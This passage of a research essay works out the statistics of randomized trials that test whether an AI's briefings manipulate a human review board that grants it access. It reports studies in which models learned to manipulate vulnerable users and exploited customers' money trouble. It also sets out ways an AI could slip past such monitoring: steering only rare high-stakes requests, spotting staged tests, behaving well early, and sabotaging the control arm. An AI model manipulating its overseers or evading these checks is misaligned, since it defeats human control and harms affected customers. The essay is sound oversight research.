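A company may also want to withhold as few briefings as possible. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) notes that equal arms are the most efficient choice when outcomes vary equally in both. From the formula in *Changing cluster composition in cluster randomised controlled trials*, a trial with λ briefed decisions for every control decision needs

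(1 + λ)² / 4λ

times as many decisions in total as one with equal arms. If the control arm gets 10% of the decisions, λ is 9 and the multiplier is 100/36, or 2.78. The total rises from 770 to about 2,139, but the number of control decisions falls from 385 to about 214. It can't fall much further, because even with unlimited briefed decisions the trial would need about half of the original 385 control decisions.

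Covert AI use also raises the number of decisions needed, because it shrinks the measured effect. If overseers get equally persuasive AI advice on a share c of control decisions, the gap between the arms shrinks to 1 − c of its true size, and n grows by a factor of 1/(1 − c)². When c is a fifth, the multiplier is 1.56 and each arm needs about 600 decisions. If they also leave a share b of the released briefings unread, the multiplier becomes 1/(1 − b − c)².

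Hickey and colleagues describe a heart-surgery trial with both problems. It compared bypass grafts from two chest arteries with grafts from one, and its planners calculated that it needed 2,928 patients. But 16.4% of the patients assigned to two arteries did not get that operation, and 3.9% of the other group did not get theirs. If all of these patients received the other group's operation, the measured effect would shrink by about a fifth, and the trial would need about 57% more patients.

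These multipliers combine. If the company randomizes overseers who make 20 decisions each, puts 10% of decisions in the control arm, and overseers covertly use AI in a fifth of that arm's decisions, the comparison needs roughly 770 × 1.95 × 2.78 × 1.56, or about 6,500 decisions.

### An AI that manipulates only some decisions

The calculations above assume that briefings have about the same influence on every request. But an AI could write honest briefings for most requests and manipulate the board only when it has the most to gain or the best chance of success.

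Language models can learn to be selective in this way. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model to write replies that would get high ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Even when only 2% of users would reward encouragement, the model learned to recognize and encourage them while responding appropriately to everyone else. The cue was strong because these users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. But the trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

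Some models are selective without any such training. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models hidden sales goals, such as persuading an airline customer to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. The customers' messages came in pairs that differed by one sentence, for example saying that money was extremely tight or that it was not an issue. Fourteen models promoted the hidden goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money trouble to do so. Across the nine open models, the goal increased the use of customers' finances to pressure them, and this increase was 10.4 points larger when money was tight than when it was not. However, models put less pressure on customers who admitted to knowing little about the subject than on those who claimed some knowledge.

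Neither study measured the effect on real people, and in the second, the company that deployed the model had supplied the goal. The two studies make selective manipulation of a review board plausible, but they don't show how often it would happen.

If the AI steers a fraction f of the requests, raising the board's approval rate by 10 points on those and not affecting the rest, the average effect is 10f points. The number of decisions needed, n, is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so it grows by a factor of about 1/f².

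| Requests the AI steers | Average effect | Decisions per arm | Time for a board that decides 1,000 requests a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 points | 385 | Under a month |
| Half | 5 points | 1,562 | 3 months |
| 10% | 1 point | About 39,000 | 6.5 years |
| 1% | 0.1 points | About 3.9 million | About 650 years |

Online companies run experiments on this scale. *Semiparametric Estimation of Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2021) cites an advertising example that needs 1.4 million customers to detect an extra 35 cents of spending per person. But no review board decides that many requests, and the AI would probably change many times before a trial that large ended.

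Stronger manipulation is easier to detect. If the AI turned every refusal into an approval among the 1% of requests it steered, the average effect would be 0.5 percentage points. The trial would then need about 157,000 decisions per arm, which would still take 26 years.

Shifts in opposite directions can also nearly cancel out, as they did in Dane County. To detect changes of the same size, a new trial would need about 190,000 cases per arm for the 0.4-point change in the bail rate, but only about 1,000 for the 5.6-point rise in agreement with the recommendation. The experimenters should therefore decide before the trial what kind of steering they suspect, and choose a measure that its effects would all shift in the same direction.

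Other statistical tests offer limited help. One kind starts by assuming that the briefing changed no decision. Every vote would then have been the same in either arm, so the analyst can reshuffle the arm labels thousands of times and see how often chance produces a gap as large as the real one. *The Reach of Treatment Effects* (2026) explains that rejecting the assumption shows that the briefing changed at least one decision. But the test may not reject it when the briefing changed only a few.

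*Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (2021) examines tests for large effects on a few cases. In its simulations, when the average effect was zero or negative, comparing averages had almost no power to detect these large effects, but tests that gave more weight to the highest outcomes could detect them. A yes-or-no vote has no unusually high outcomes, so to use these tests, members would have to record how strongly they favour approval, for example from 0 to 100.

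### Looking where manipulation is likely

If the experimenters can guess which requests the AI would steer, they can analyse those separately. Suppose 10% of requests are high-stakes, and the AI steers all of these and no others. The effect among high-stakes requests is then the full 10 points, so each arm needs only 385 of them, instead of about 39,000 requests of all kinds.

The benefit depends on the quality of the guess. If a group contains a share w of all requests and a share s of the steered ones, analysing only that group multiplies the number of requests that have to come in by

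w / s².

The multiplier is 0.1 when the high-stakes tenth contains every steered request and 0.4 when it contains half of them. When it contains only 30%, the multiplier is 1.1, so the company would do better to analyse everything together.

High-stakes requests may also be too rare. If 40 arrive each year, collecting the 770 needed for two arms would take about 19 years. An AI might avoid high-stakes requests and obtain dangerous access through a series of small ones, which the study would not include.

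Searching many groups also makes false alarms more likely. With 20 groups and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is about 64%. Dividing the 5% among the groups solves this, but it raises the number of decisions needed in each arm of each group from 385 to 732. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections can hide real risks, and recommend reporting both corrected and uncorrected results. A sensible compromise is to treat an uncorrected finding as a reason to check the briefings in that group.

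Software could also choose the group. The best detectors that Jiang and colleagues trained were 79% accurate at judging, from the reply alone, whether a sales push exploited the customer's situation. Suppose a similar detector flags 79% of manipulative briefings and 21% of honest ones, and 1% of briefings are manipulative. It would flag about 22% of all briefings, and 3.7% of those would be manipulative. The AI writes briefings for both arms, so the experimenters could compare only the flagged requests across the arms. This would reduce the number of decisions needed per arm from 3.9 million to about 1.4 million. The real reduction could be smaller, because the detectors did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data.

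Staging tempting cases is more promising than waiting for them to occur. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much one test result should change someone's beliefs. Suppose a manipulative AI would misbehave in a staged request 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. One clean result, in which the AI doesn't misbehave, then divides the odds that it is manipulative by nine. In ordinary use, where the manipulative AI might cause harm once in 1,000 cases and the acceptable one half as often, it would take about 4,400 clean cases to reduce the odds by the same factor.

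Staged requests work only if the AI can't tell them from real ones. If it recognizes them and behaves well in each one, running more adds little evidence. Staged requests also show only what the AI writes, so the company would still need a randomized comparison to find out whether the board believes it.

### Getting more from each request

Two overseers can judge the same request separately, one with the briefing and one without, while only one of their decisions takes effect. The overseer who gets the briefing is chosen at random, so that one overseer's strictness doesn't affect only one side of the comparison. Pairing the decisions removes the effect of differences between requests, which cause much of the random variation.

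Suppose the two overseers disagree on 30% of requests. In 20% only the briefed overseer approves, and in 10% only the unbriefed one does, so the difference is again 10 points. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, compares these two kinds of disagreement. If d is the share of pairs that disagree and δ is the difference in approval rates, the number of pairs is

(zα√d + zβ√(d − δ²))² / δ² = (1.96√0.30 + 0.84√0.29)² / 0.10² ≈ 234.

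The trial uses 234 requests instead of 770, although overseers make 468 decisions. The saving depends on how often the overseers agree. If they disagreed on half of the requests, as they would if their votes were unrelated, the trial would need 391 requests and 782 decisions. That would save the overseers no time.

*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) used McNemar's test to plan a similar comparison of chatbots with and without an added safety layer, and calculated a minimum of 197 conversations per model.

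Covariate adjustment uses information from before the draw to explain some of the variation between requests. In the earlier example, the board approved at least 90% of narrow requests and at most 25% of broad ones. If the analyst compares the arms separately for each kind of request and averages the two differences, the variance term in the formula falls from 0.49 to about 0.21, and the trial needs 163 decisions per arm instead of 385. The information has to date from before the draw because the briefing could affect anything that members record later.

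Pairing and adjustment reduce random variation, but neither makes it practical to search for rare manipulation, because the number of decisions needed still grows as 1/f², where f is the share of requests the AI steers. If the AI steers 1% of requests and paired overseers disagree on 30%, the trial still needs about 2.4 million pairs.

### Checking the results early

A company might want to stop before all 770 decisions are in if the first 300 already suggest that briefings are misleading the board. But repeated checks at the usual 5% threshold produce too many false alarms. A simple solution is to divide the 5% among the planned checks. Five checks at 1% each keep the total risk of a false alarm to at most 5%, but they raise the maximum number of decisions from 385 to 573 per arm.

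The O'Brien–Fleming method needs a smaller maximum sample. It requires very strong evidence at the first check and less at each later one, until the threshold at the last check is close to the usual one. Five evenly spaced checks raise the maximum by only about 3%, to 396 per arm, but the first check will rarely stop the trial. The same limit on the overall false-positive rate has to cover any planned extension, such as the extra decisions that the company agreed to collect if the result was unclear.

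### Rare harms

Harmful approvals matter most to the company, but they are harder to study than votes because they are less common. In the earlier example, 6% of briefed requests and 3% of control requests led to harm. Detecting this difference takes 746 requests per arm, almost twice as many as detecting the change in approvals. If both rates were a tenth as high, it would take about 7,810 requests per arm.

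A record without any harm may be weak evidence too. According to Kaur, 299 clean cases make a harm rate of 1% implausible, because a system with that rate would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. For a rate of 0.1%, the same test requires 2,995 clean cases. Kaur also calculates that 520 clean cases do little to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before seeing those cases would still give the higher one a probability of about 43% afterward.

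### When the trial finds no significant effect

Suppose the board approves 60 of 100 briefed requests and 50 of 100 control requests. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a decrease of 4 percentage points to an increase of 24, so the result isn't statistically significant. Reporting that the briefings had no effect would be a mistake, because the data are also compatible with a large effect. Gan points out that a non-significant result can mean either that there is no effect or that the trial missed it, and statistics alone can't distinguish the two. Calculating the trial's power from the observed result doesn't help, because that figure only restates the p-value.

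Some AI safety research is open to this misreading. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists trials of whether AI helps people with tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One trial compared 15 teams and found no significant benefit. In a laboratory pilot with ten people, the results favoured the group with AI, but the pilot was too small to settle the question.

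Vaccaro and colleagues recommend following a non-significant result with an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect larger than a chosen size. The company chooses the largest effect it would tolerate, such as 3 points in either direction. It then tests separately whether the true effect is below +3 and whether it is above −3. At the 5% level, both tests succeed when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −3 and +3.

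If the briefings have no effect and the approval rate is about 50%, a trial with an 80% chance of passing both tests needs

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × (0.25 + 0.25) / 0.03² ≈ 4,758

decisions per arm. The first z value is lower than 1.96 because each test looks in only one direction. The second is higher than 0.84 because both tests have to succeed. A company that worries only about extra approvals can run just the upper test, which takes 3,435 decisions per arm.

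Suppose a trial with 5,000 decisions per arm finds approval rates of 50.5% and 50.0%. The 90% interval for the difference runs from −1.1 to +2.1 points. The company can then say that, on average, the briefings changed the approval rate by less than 3 points, but not that the AI manipulated nobody. An AI that turned 20 refusals into approvals in every 1,000 requests would raise the rate by only 2 points, and those 20 could include the most dangerous requests of the year.

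### Decisions that happen only once

Some important decisions come up only once, such as whether to let the AI manage its own permissions. A random draw can determine whether the board gets a briefing on that question, but the company will see only one vote and have nothing to compare it with.

Several panels could consider the same question separately, with briefings for a random half of them. But with only a few panels, a result that is significant at the 5% level is impossible or unlikely. With three panels in each group, even a perfect split, in which every briefed panel approves and every unbriefed panel refuses, has a two-sided p-value of 2/20, or 10%. With four in each group, a perfect split has a p-value of 2/70, or 2.9%, but no other split is significant. Even if the briefing raised a panel's chance of approving from 10% to 90%, eight panels would split perfectly only 43% of the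 time.

Trials on routine requests can show how easily briefings sway the board in general. They show much less about the briefing for the one big decision, because an AI could be honest in thousands of small cases and mislead the board only in that one. The company could split the decision into smaller, reversible steps, such as handing over one permission at a time. This would limit the damage from any one vote, but the AI could still write honest briefings until the last step and then mislead the board.

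## What decisions made without the AI cost

A briefing that helps the board also protects the people its decisions affect, such as customers whose records the AI would read with the board's approval. People affected by decisions in the control arm lose that protection. Two trials in child protection indicate roughly how much harm this can do.

### Two child-protection trials

In one Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. They have a few minutes for each report and investigate about 30% of them. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a trial there that ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. For some families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years. For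 the others, the team saw no score and worked from its usual records.

The researchers randomized households, identified by the mother, and a family stayed in the same arm if someone reported it again. Children in the control arm later had 166 hospital admissions for injury per 1,000 children. Access to the score lowered this by an estimated 34, or 21%. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of withholding the score runs from 3 fewer admissions per 1,000 children to 71 more, so the true effect could be zero. If half of the children were in the control arm, the estimate amounts to about 80 extra admissions over the whole trial. An earlier version of the paper, Grimon and Mills (2025), put the reduction at 29%.

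The evidence is somewhat stronger for a combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, which improved by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). About 1.5% of control children were among the worst-off 1% of the whole sample on this index, and access to the score lowered that share by 0.9 percentage points, or about 9 children per 1,000 (interval 3 to 15). The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

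The second trial covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports that giving supervisors a risk score alongside the case records reduced later referrals for maltreatment and increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk. The additional later referrals were therefore a cost of deciding without the score. Whether the lower number of foster-care placements was also a cost depends on how many of the extra placements made with the score were necessary.

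The trials only partly support each other, because the Colorado score had no significant effect on repeat reports. Grimon and Mills consider repeat reports a noisy measure of harm, since they depend on who happens to be watching a family.

The Colorado trial also shows that the harm done by withholding the score can be impossible to see from the decisions alone. Teams investigated about the same share of families with and without the score, and access to it did not make them investigate high-scoring children more often. But with the score, they investigated more children who later came to harm and fewer who were in better health.

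### When the control arm does better

Advice doesn't always help. The Dane County judges moved toward the algorithm's recommendations without becoming measurably more accurate, and the developers in METR's first trial worked more slowly with AI. Eiermann's *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* notes that research on the effects of risk-scoring tools has produced conflicting results. His study used more than a million maltreatment investigations in 121 US counties. Where agencies adopted the tools, they confirmed maltreatment less often among Hispanic and Black children and more often among high-risk children. The study was not randomized, and a confirmation is only the agency's conclusion, so these figures don't show whether children became safer.

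If the AI's briefings mislead the board, the control arm is safer. In the earlier example where briefings added four errors per 100 requests, withholding 100 briefings would have prevented about four errors.

Withholding information can also slow decisions. Some child-welfare agencies have tried "blind removals", in which the people deciding whether to take a child from home don't see information that could reveal the child's race. Baron, Goldstein and Ryan (2023), in *The Push for Racial Equity in Child Welfare*, found that this had no effect on racial disparities but substantially increased the time to removal. The Colorado score made no significant difference to how long teams discussed a case. If the review board needed an extra half hour for each unbriefed request, 214 of them would add 107 hours.

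### Weighing the cost against the chance of manipulation

Leaving time aside, the expected cost of the control arm is

control decisions × loss in accuracy × harm per error.

When a tenth of decisions go without a briefing, the company needs about 214 control decisions to detect a 10-point change in approvals. If the board is 10 points less accurate without briefings, it makes about 21 extra errors in those decisions (214 × 0.10).

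The benefit of the trial depends on how likely the AI is to be manipulative. Suppose a manipulative AI's briefings would add 10 points of error to the next 50,000 decisions, or 5,000 errors. A trial with 80% power would prevent 4,000 of them on average. If q is the probability, before the trial, that the AI is manipulative, the trial pays when

q × 4,000 > 21.4,

which means when q is above about 0.5%. The harm per error cancels out as long as it is the same on both sides.

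This threshold is low because the assumptions favour the trial. One assumption is that the same AI will brief the board on 50,000 more requests, which would take over four years at 1,000 a month. If a new model replaces that AI after six months, the trial takes up 2,139 of the 6,000 requests and leaves about 3,900. The threshold then rises to about 7%, and the company has to test the new model as well.

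The calculation also treats a detected rise in approvals as a detected manipulation, but honest briefings can raise approvals too. If the company counts errors instead, using the difference in harmful and harmless approvals, it needs about 280 control decisions and the threshold is about 0.7%. The extra decisions are worth it because a company that dropped any adviser whose briefings raised approvals could lose a helpful one, which would lead to about 5,000 more errors over the 50,000 decisions to come. Counting errors makes this mistake very unlikely, because briefings that improve accuracy by 10 points will almost never appear significantly harmful.

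The company must also act on the result. If managers would ignore half of all positive findings, the threshold doubles.

The most important assumption is that the AI manipulates the board on every request. If it does so on only some requests, the company needs a larger control arm and prevents fewer errors. The table keeps a tenth of decisions in the control arm and uses the same 10-point effects.

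| Requests the AI steers | Control decisions needed | Extra errors if the AI is honest | Errors prevented on average if it is manipulative | Trial pays if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 214 | 21 | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| Half | About 870 | 87 | 2,000 | 4.3% |
| 10% | About 21,700 | 2,170 | 400 | Never |
| 1% | About 2.2 million | 220,000 | 40 | Never |

In the last two rows, the trial would cause more errors than it could prevent, even if the company were certain that the AI was manipulative. If the company can guess which tenth of requests the AI steers, it needs only 214 control decisions from that group, and the threshold is about 5%.

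### How large the control arm should be

Statisticians have studied a similar trade-off in medicine. Doctors use risk scores to decide whom to treat, but successful treatment then makes high-risk patients look safe in the data. If someone updates the score with those data, it will underestimate the danger. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, propose a holdout set, a random group of patients whose doctors don't see the score. The total cost is

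k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n),

where N is the number of patients and n is the number held out. Each held-out patient has an expected cost of k₁. Each of the others has an expected cost of k₂(n), which falls as n grows because more data make the updated score more accurate.

Their main example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy, which doctors can help prevent with aspirin. Using synthetic data modelled on a real score, with 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimate that the best holdout is 10,271 women, or about 2.6%. A second method gives 13,313, but the expected number of pre-eclampsia cases is almost the same (8,164 rather than 8,172), so the exact size hardly matters near the best one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise choosing a holdout that is slightly too large over one that is too small, because total harm can rise faster when the holdout is too small.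 When the score's squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, the best holdout grows with the square root of the population, so four times as many patients need a holdout only twice as large.

The review board's control arm has a different purpose, which is to detect a bad adviser. But the company can choose its size in the same way, by minimizing

0.10n + q × (1 − power) × 5,000,

where n is the number of control decisions. The first term is the errors made in the control arm, and the second is the expected errors from manipulation that the trial misses. If q is 1%, the best n is about 200, and expected errors fall from 50 without a trial to about 32. If q is 10%, the best n is about 450, and they fall from 500 to about 55. Ten times the suspicion justifies only a little more than twice as many control decisions, because by then the trial already has 98% power and there is little left to gain.

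### Stopping when people are being harmed

The company can agree in advance to stop withholding briefings if the control arm does badly. Suppose it expects about 3% of control decisions to be harmful approvals, and agrees to stop if it finds five among the first 50. If the true rate is 3%, it has about a 2% chance of stopping needlessly. If the rate is 13%, it will stop about 80% of the time.

Stopping early loses most of the information the trial could provide. With 50 control decisions and 450 briefed ones, the trial has only about a 27% chance of detecting a 10-point change in approvals. The stopping rule also doesn't count needless refusals, which the company can't identify.

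Delay is the more serious difficulty. At 1,000 requests a month, the board would finish all 2,139 decisions in just over two months, but each outcome takes 90 days to establish, so only harms discovered early could trigger the stopping rule. Some harms take time to appear. In Colorado, the estimated improvement in the harm index was 0.062 standard deviations among children referred in the first year, whom the researchers could follow for longer, compared with 0.050 in the full sample.

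A slower trial makes the rule more useful. If the company withholds only 1% of briefings, it makes 10 control decisions a month and can stop after a few bad outcomes. But it needs about 20 months to collect enough decisions, and by then it may have replaced the AI.

A stopping rule also gives the AI a way to end the trial. If the AI could tell that the board had approved a request without a briefing, it could misuse the resulting access to make unaided decisions look dangerous. This is another reason to hide from the AI which decisions are made without a briefing. The company should investigate how each harm came about before counting it toward the limit.

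### Changing the shares as results come in

Under adaptive assignment, the experimenters first split decisions equally between the arms, then send more to whichever arm is doing better. Fewer people end up in the worse arm, but a simple comparison of the arms can mislead if the requests change at the same time.

The distortion is the same as when the company withholds fewer briefings on high-stakes requests. The analyst can correct it in a similar way, by comparing the arms within each month and then averaging the differences. But once the shares have shifted, each month's control arm may be very small.

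Like a stopping rule, adaptive assignment works poorly when outcomes are slow to arrive. It also rewards an AI for behaving well at the start, because honest briefings in the first month can shrink the control arm and leave the company less likely to notice if later briefings become dishonest. A minimum share for the control arm, such as 5%, limits this risk, but a fixed share seems safer for a trial meant to detect manipulation.

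### Leaving out the gravest requests

Excluding high-stakes requests from the control arm is the most obvious way to reduce harm. Suppose a tenth of requests are high-stakes, and an error on one does as much damage as 20 ordinary errors. A control arm with 214 requests of both kinds then does as much harm as about 62 ordinary errors. If all 214 are ordinary, the harm falls to about 21 errors.

But these high-stakes requests are the ones where the AI would gain most from manipulation. If 5,000 of the next 50,000 requests are high-stakes and the AI manipulates the board only on those, it could cause 500 errors, equivalent to 10,000 ordinary ones. A trial that excludes high-stakes requests cannot detect this, however large it is, and an AI that learns of the exclusion will know which requests are not being tested.

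The Colorado trial suggests a compromise. State law there requires an investigation after certain allegations, such as a clear report of sexual abuse, whatever the family's history or score. The company could also set rules that apply in both arms, for example that the AI can never edit its own logs and that high-stakes access expires after a day. These rules would limit the damage from a bad decision, and the board could still decide everything else with or without a briefing. When a rule fully determines a decision, that decision provides no information about the briefing's influence, but withholding the briefing can't change the result either.

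### Shadow decisions

A shadow decision is a decision that experimenters record for comparison but nobody carries out. A briefed panel could decide every request as usual while a second panel, voting without the briefing, makes the shadow decisions. No customer would depend on an unaided decision, and the difference between the two panels' approval rates would still estimate the decision effect, provided the panels are similar or swap roles at random.

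Nobody carries out the shadow decision, so it has no outcome. The company can still learn something from the decisions that took effect. Suppose the panels vote on 100 requests with the following results.

| Votes | Requests | What the company learns |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 45 | Outcomes known, but the briefing made no difference |
| Only the briefed panel approves | 15 | 11 harmless and 4 harmful |
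| Only the shadow panel approves | 5 | Nothing, because the AI never got access |
| Both refuse | 35 | Nothing, but the briefing made no difference |

The shadow panel would have refused the 15 requests that only the briefed panel approved. That would have prevented 4 harms but added 11 needless refusals, for a net 7 more errors than the briefed panel made. On the 5 requests that only the shadow panel approved, it would have made between 5 fewer errors and 5 more. The briefings therefore prevented between 2 and 12 errors per 100 requests. In this example the company knows that the briefings helped, but it might not if there were more requests in the third row.

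Shadow decisions also take staff time, and members may vote carelessly if they know their votes have no effect. The company can reduce this carelessness by letting a few unbriefed votes take effect and revealing which ones only after both panels have voted. In the paired design described earlier, with 234 requests, the unbriefed vote took effect about half the time, which would cause about 12 extra errors if working without the briefing lowered accuracy by 10 points. If the unbriefed vote takes effect 5% of the time, about 12 unbriefed decisions are carried out, with about one extra error expected. High-stakes requests could stay in the trial as pure shadow decisions. This seems the best of the four methods for a company that can staff a second panel, though its main drawback is that it doesn't give a precise estimate of the outcome effect.

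### Whether it is fair to withhold

Medical researchers often justify a control group by equipoise, meaning real uncertainty about which arm is better. The Colorado trial had a good case for equipoise because experts disagreed about whether such algorithms help, and some states had held back from using them for fear of bias. Families in the control arm also got the county's existing service, and their social workers could look up nearly all the records behind the score by hand.

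The break-even calculation doesn't provide the same justification. If the company thinks there is a 1% chance that its AI is manipulative, the trial is worth running, but the company also believes that people in the control arm will almost certainly be worse off. With a 10-point gain from honest briefings and a 10-point loss from manipulative ones, the two arms are equally good only when the chance that the AI is manipulative is 50%. When that chance is between 0.5% and 50%, some people in the trial face a higher risk for the benefit of others.

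Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues defend this kind of exchange, arguing that a holdout confines the harm to a small group, whereas without one the score becomes less accurate for everybody. They accept that a holdout should not be used where it would be unacceptable for even one person to go without the score. Their argument is strongest when the people who are harmed also benefit. A customer whose records come up in many requests may gain from the trial overall, but someone whose only case falls in the control arm does not.

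The unit of randomization affects how widely the burden is shared. Colorado children averaged 2.2 referrals during the trial, and a family in the control arm went without the score each time. Grimon and Mills contrast this with an earlier trial by Fitzpatrick and colleagues, which randomized each day's team separately. That spread the burden over more families, but many of them moved between arms, which made long-term effects harder to measure. Randomizing the review board's projects as a whole would concentrate the burden as in Colorado, because every unaided decision would fall on the customers of projects in the control arm.

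Deciding without the AI may also harm some groups more than others. In Colorado, the estimated benefit of the score was larger for Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children, although the differences were not statistically significant. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool investigated Black children at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other children, and the gap nearly disappeared when the tool was available. Only 170 children in the sample were Black, so the size of this gap is uncertain. The company should still check who is affected by its control decisions, because an acceptable average can hide a large harm to one group.

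Consent is difficult to get from the people who bear the risk. Families whom the Colorado teams decided not to investigate often never learned that anyone had reported them, and a consent form would have told them. The customers in a database usually don't know that an AI has asked to read it. If the company asked for their consent, those who agreed might differ from the rest. Board members can consent for themselves, though some may refuse to work without the briefing, but they can't consent for customers. An ethics committee independent of the company could review the plan on the customers' behalf, and the company could publish the plan and let people opt out before the random draw.

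Some people may object to random assignment itself, even if they would accept either arm as a policy for everyone, because it seems to treat them as test subjects. But a company that gives every overseer untested briefings is also taking a risk with its customers, and it learns much less. The public also may not see the control arm as the deprived one. Grimon and Mills cite a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which most Americans were not optimistic about the benefits of AI in areas such as criminal justice.

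The trial is easiest to defend while the company is still introducing briefings and can't yet provide them for every request. Some decisions have to be made without one anyway, and choosing them at random is fair. Once every decision comes with a briefing, the company has to take briefings away to create a control arm, so it is better to start with shadow decisions.

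## When unaided humans cannot judge the task

A shadow panel is useful only if its members can tell safe requests from dangerous ones. Most of them probably can when the AI asks to read a customer database. But if it asks to replace the company's encryption software with code it has written, perhaps nobody on the board can follow the code. If members without a briefing have to guess, the company can still measure how far briefings change the votes, but it can't use the unbriefed votes to check the briefed ones.

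### Comparing votes with guesses

Suppose two panels vote on every request, one with the briefing and one without. Let a₁ be the briefed panel's accuracy. Let a₀ be the other panel's unaided accuracy, meaning the share of requests that it judges correctly without the AI's briefing. On a yes-or-no vote, the panels disagree when exactly one of them is right. If their errors are independent, this happens at a rate of

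a₁(1 − a₀) + (1 − a₁)a₀.

When the unaided panel is 80% accurate, it disagrees with the briefed panel on 23% of requests if the briefed panel is 95% accurate, and on 35% if the briefed panel is 75% accurate. The company could therefore take a rise in disagreement as a sign that the briefings had got worse. When the unaided panel is 50% accurate, the panels disagree on half of all requests in both cases, because random guesses match any vote half the time.

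The same formula can be written as

½ − ½(2a₀ − 1)(2a₁ − 1).

When the briefed panel's accuracy changes, disagreement changes by only 2a₀ − 1 times as much. The number of requests needed to detect a change in disagreement depends on the inverse square of that change, so it grows roughly as 1/(2a₀ − 1)². The table uses the earlier formula for comparing two proportions, with 80% power. The company wants to tell from disagreement alone whether a new version of the AI has lowered the briefed panel's accuracy from 95% to 75%.

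| Unaided accuracy | Disagreement with the old version | Disagreement with the new version | Requests needed for each version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14% | 30% | About 100 |
| 80% | 23% | 35% | About 220 |
| 70% | 32% | 40% | About 560 |
| 60% | 41% | 45% | About 2,400 |
| 55% | 45.5% | 47.5% | About 9,700 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

The two panels may make the same mistakes, for example because both read the AI's misleading wording of the request. Suppose the unaided panel is right half the time, and the briefed panel is right on all of those requests and some others. The panels then disagree on 45% of requests if the briefed panel is 95% accurate, but on only 25% if it is 75% accurate. A company that took low disagreement as a good sign would therefore prefer the worse briefings.

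People who can't judge a request may also defer to the AI instead of guessing at random. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) warns that evaluators who know or can guess what a model would claim are likely to be influenced by it, even if the model never presents its case. A request for access already implies that the AI considers the access justified. If most requests are harmless, a panel that approves everything will still be right most of the time.

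The company should therefore compare how often the unbriefed panel approves harmless requests with how often it approves harmful ones. If the two rates are equal, the panel is guessing, however high its overall accuracy. How often it disagrees with the briefed panel then depends only on how many requests the briefed panel approves, not on which ones.

### What later outcomes add

If auditors can find out how approved requests turned out, the company doesn't have to treat the unaided votes as a standard. It can use the harmful and harmless approvals in each arm to compare their errors, as described earlier, even if people in the control arm are guessing. This would reveal briefings that lead to worse decisions than guessing.

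But an AI can easily do better than that and still manipulate the board. Suppose the board judges 90% of requests correctly after an honest briefing, and the AI misleads it into the wrong decision on 2% of requests. In every 1,000 requests, the briefed board makes 118 errors, of which 98 are ordinary and 20 are caused by the AI. If the board has to guess in the control arm, it makes about 500. The briefings would therefore appear to prevent about 382 errors, and the AI would pass the trial.

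More generally, if the AI misleads the board on a share f of requests, briefings still reduce errors as long as

(1 − f) × 0.9 > a₀.

If the board is 80% accurate without briefings, the AI could mislead it on up to 11% of requests before the briefings did more harm than good. That limit rises to 44% if the overseers would otherwise be guessing.

Auditors might still discover the 20 errors if they were harmful approvals and the harm became known. The company could then check those briefings for false claims without a control arm. A neutral adviser would be a more demanding comparison. If the board were 90% accurate with the neutral adviser's briefings, the AI's briefings would add 1.8 percentage points of error. Detecting this would take about 4,700 requests per arm.

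For some requests, the auditors can't judge the outcome either. A weakness in the new encryption code might stay hidden for years, and auditors who don't understand the code can't tell which votes were right.

### How accurate people are without the AI

Whether overseers are guessing depends on the task, and a few experiments have measured it. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, 192 online participants each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. They answered alone, questioned an older OpenAI model that had got three of the four right, and then answered again. In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. They read GPT-4's answer to each question and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. A separate group of ten people did the research without AI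 help.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested lie detection with 545 people, who read transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. After guessing who was honest, participants saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. The researchers selected the AI's guesses so that 20%, 40% or 60% of them were right, and told about half the participants which figure applied.

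*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) asked 507 people to choose between two claims about a little-known technology. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one defending each claim. Others questioned a single copy, which had to defend one claim whether or not it was true.

| Task | Chance | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
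|---|---|---|---|
| Law, medicine and Lojban, without research (Recchia and colleagues) | 50% | 55% | 71% |
| Similar questions, with web research (Recchia and colleagues) | 50% | 73% | 74% |
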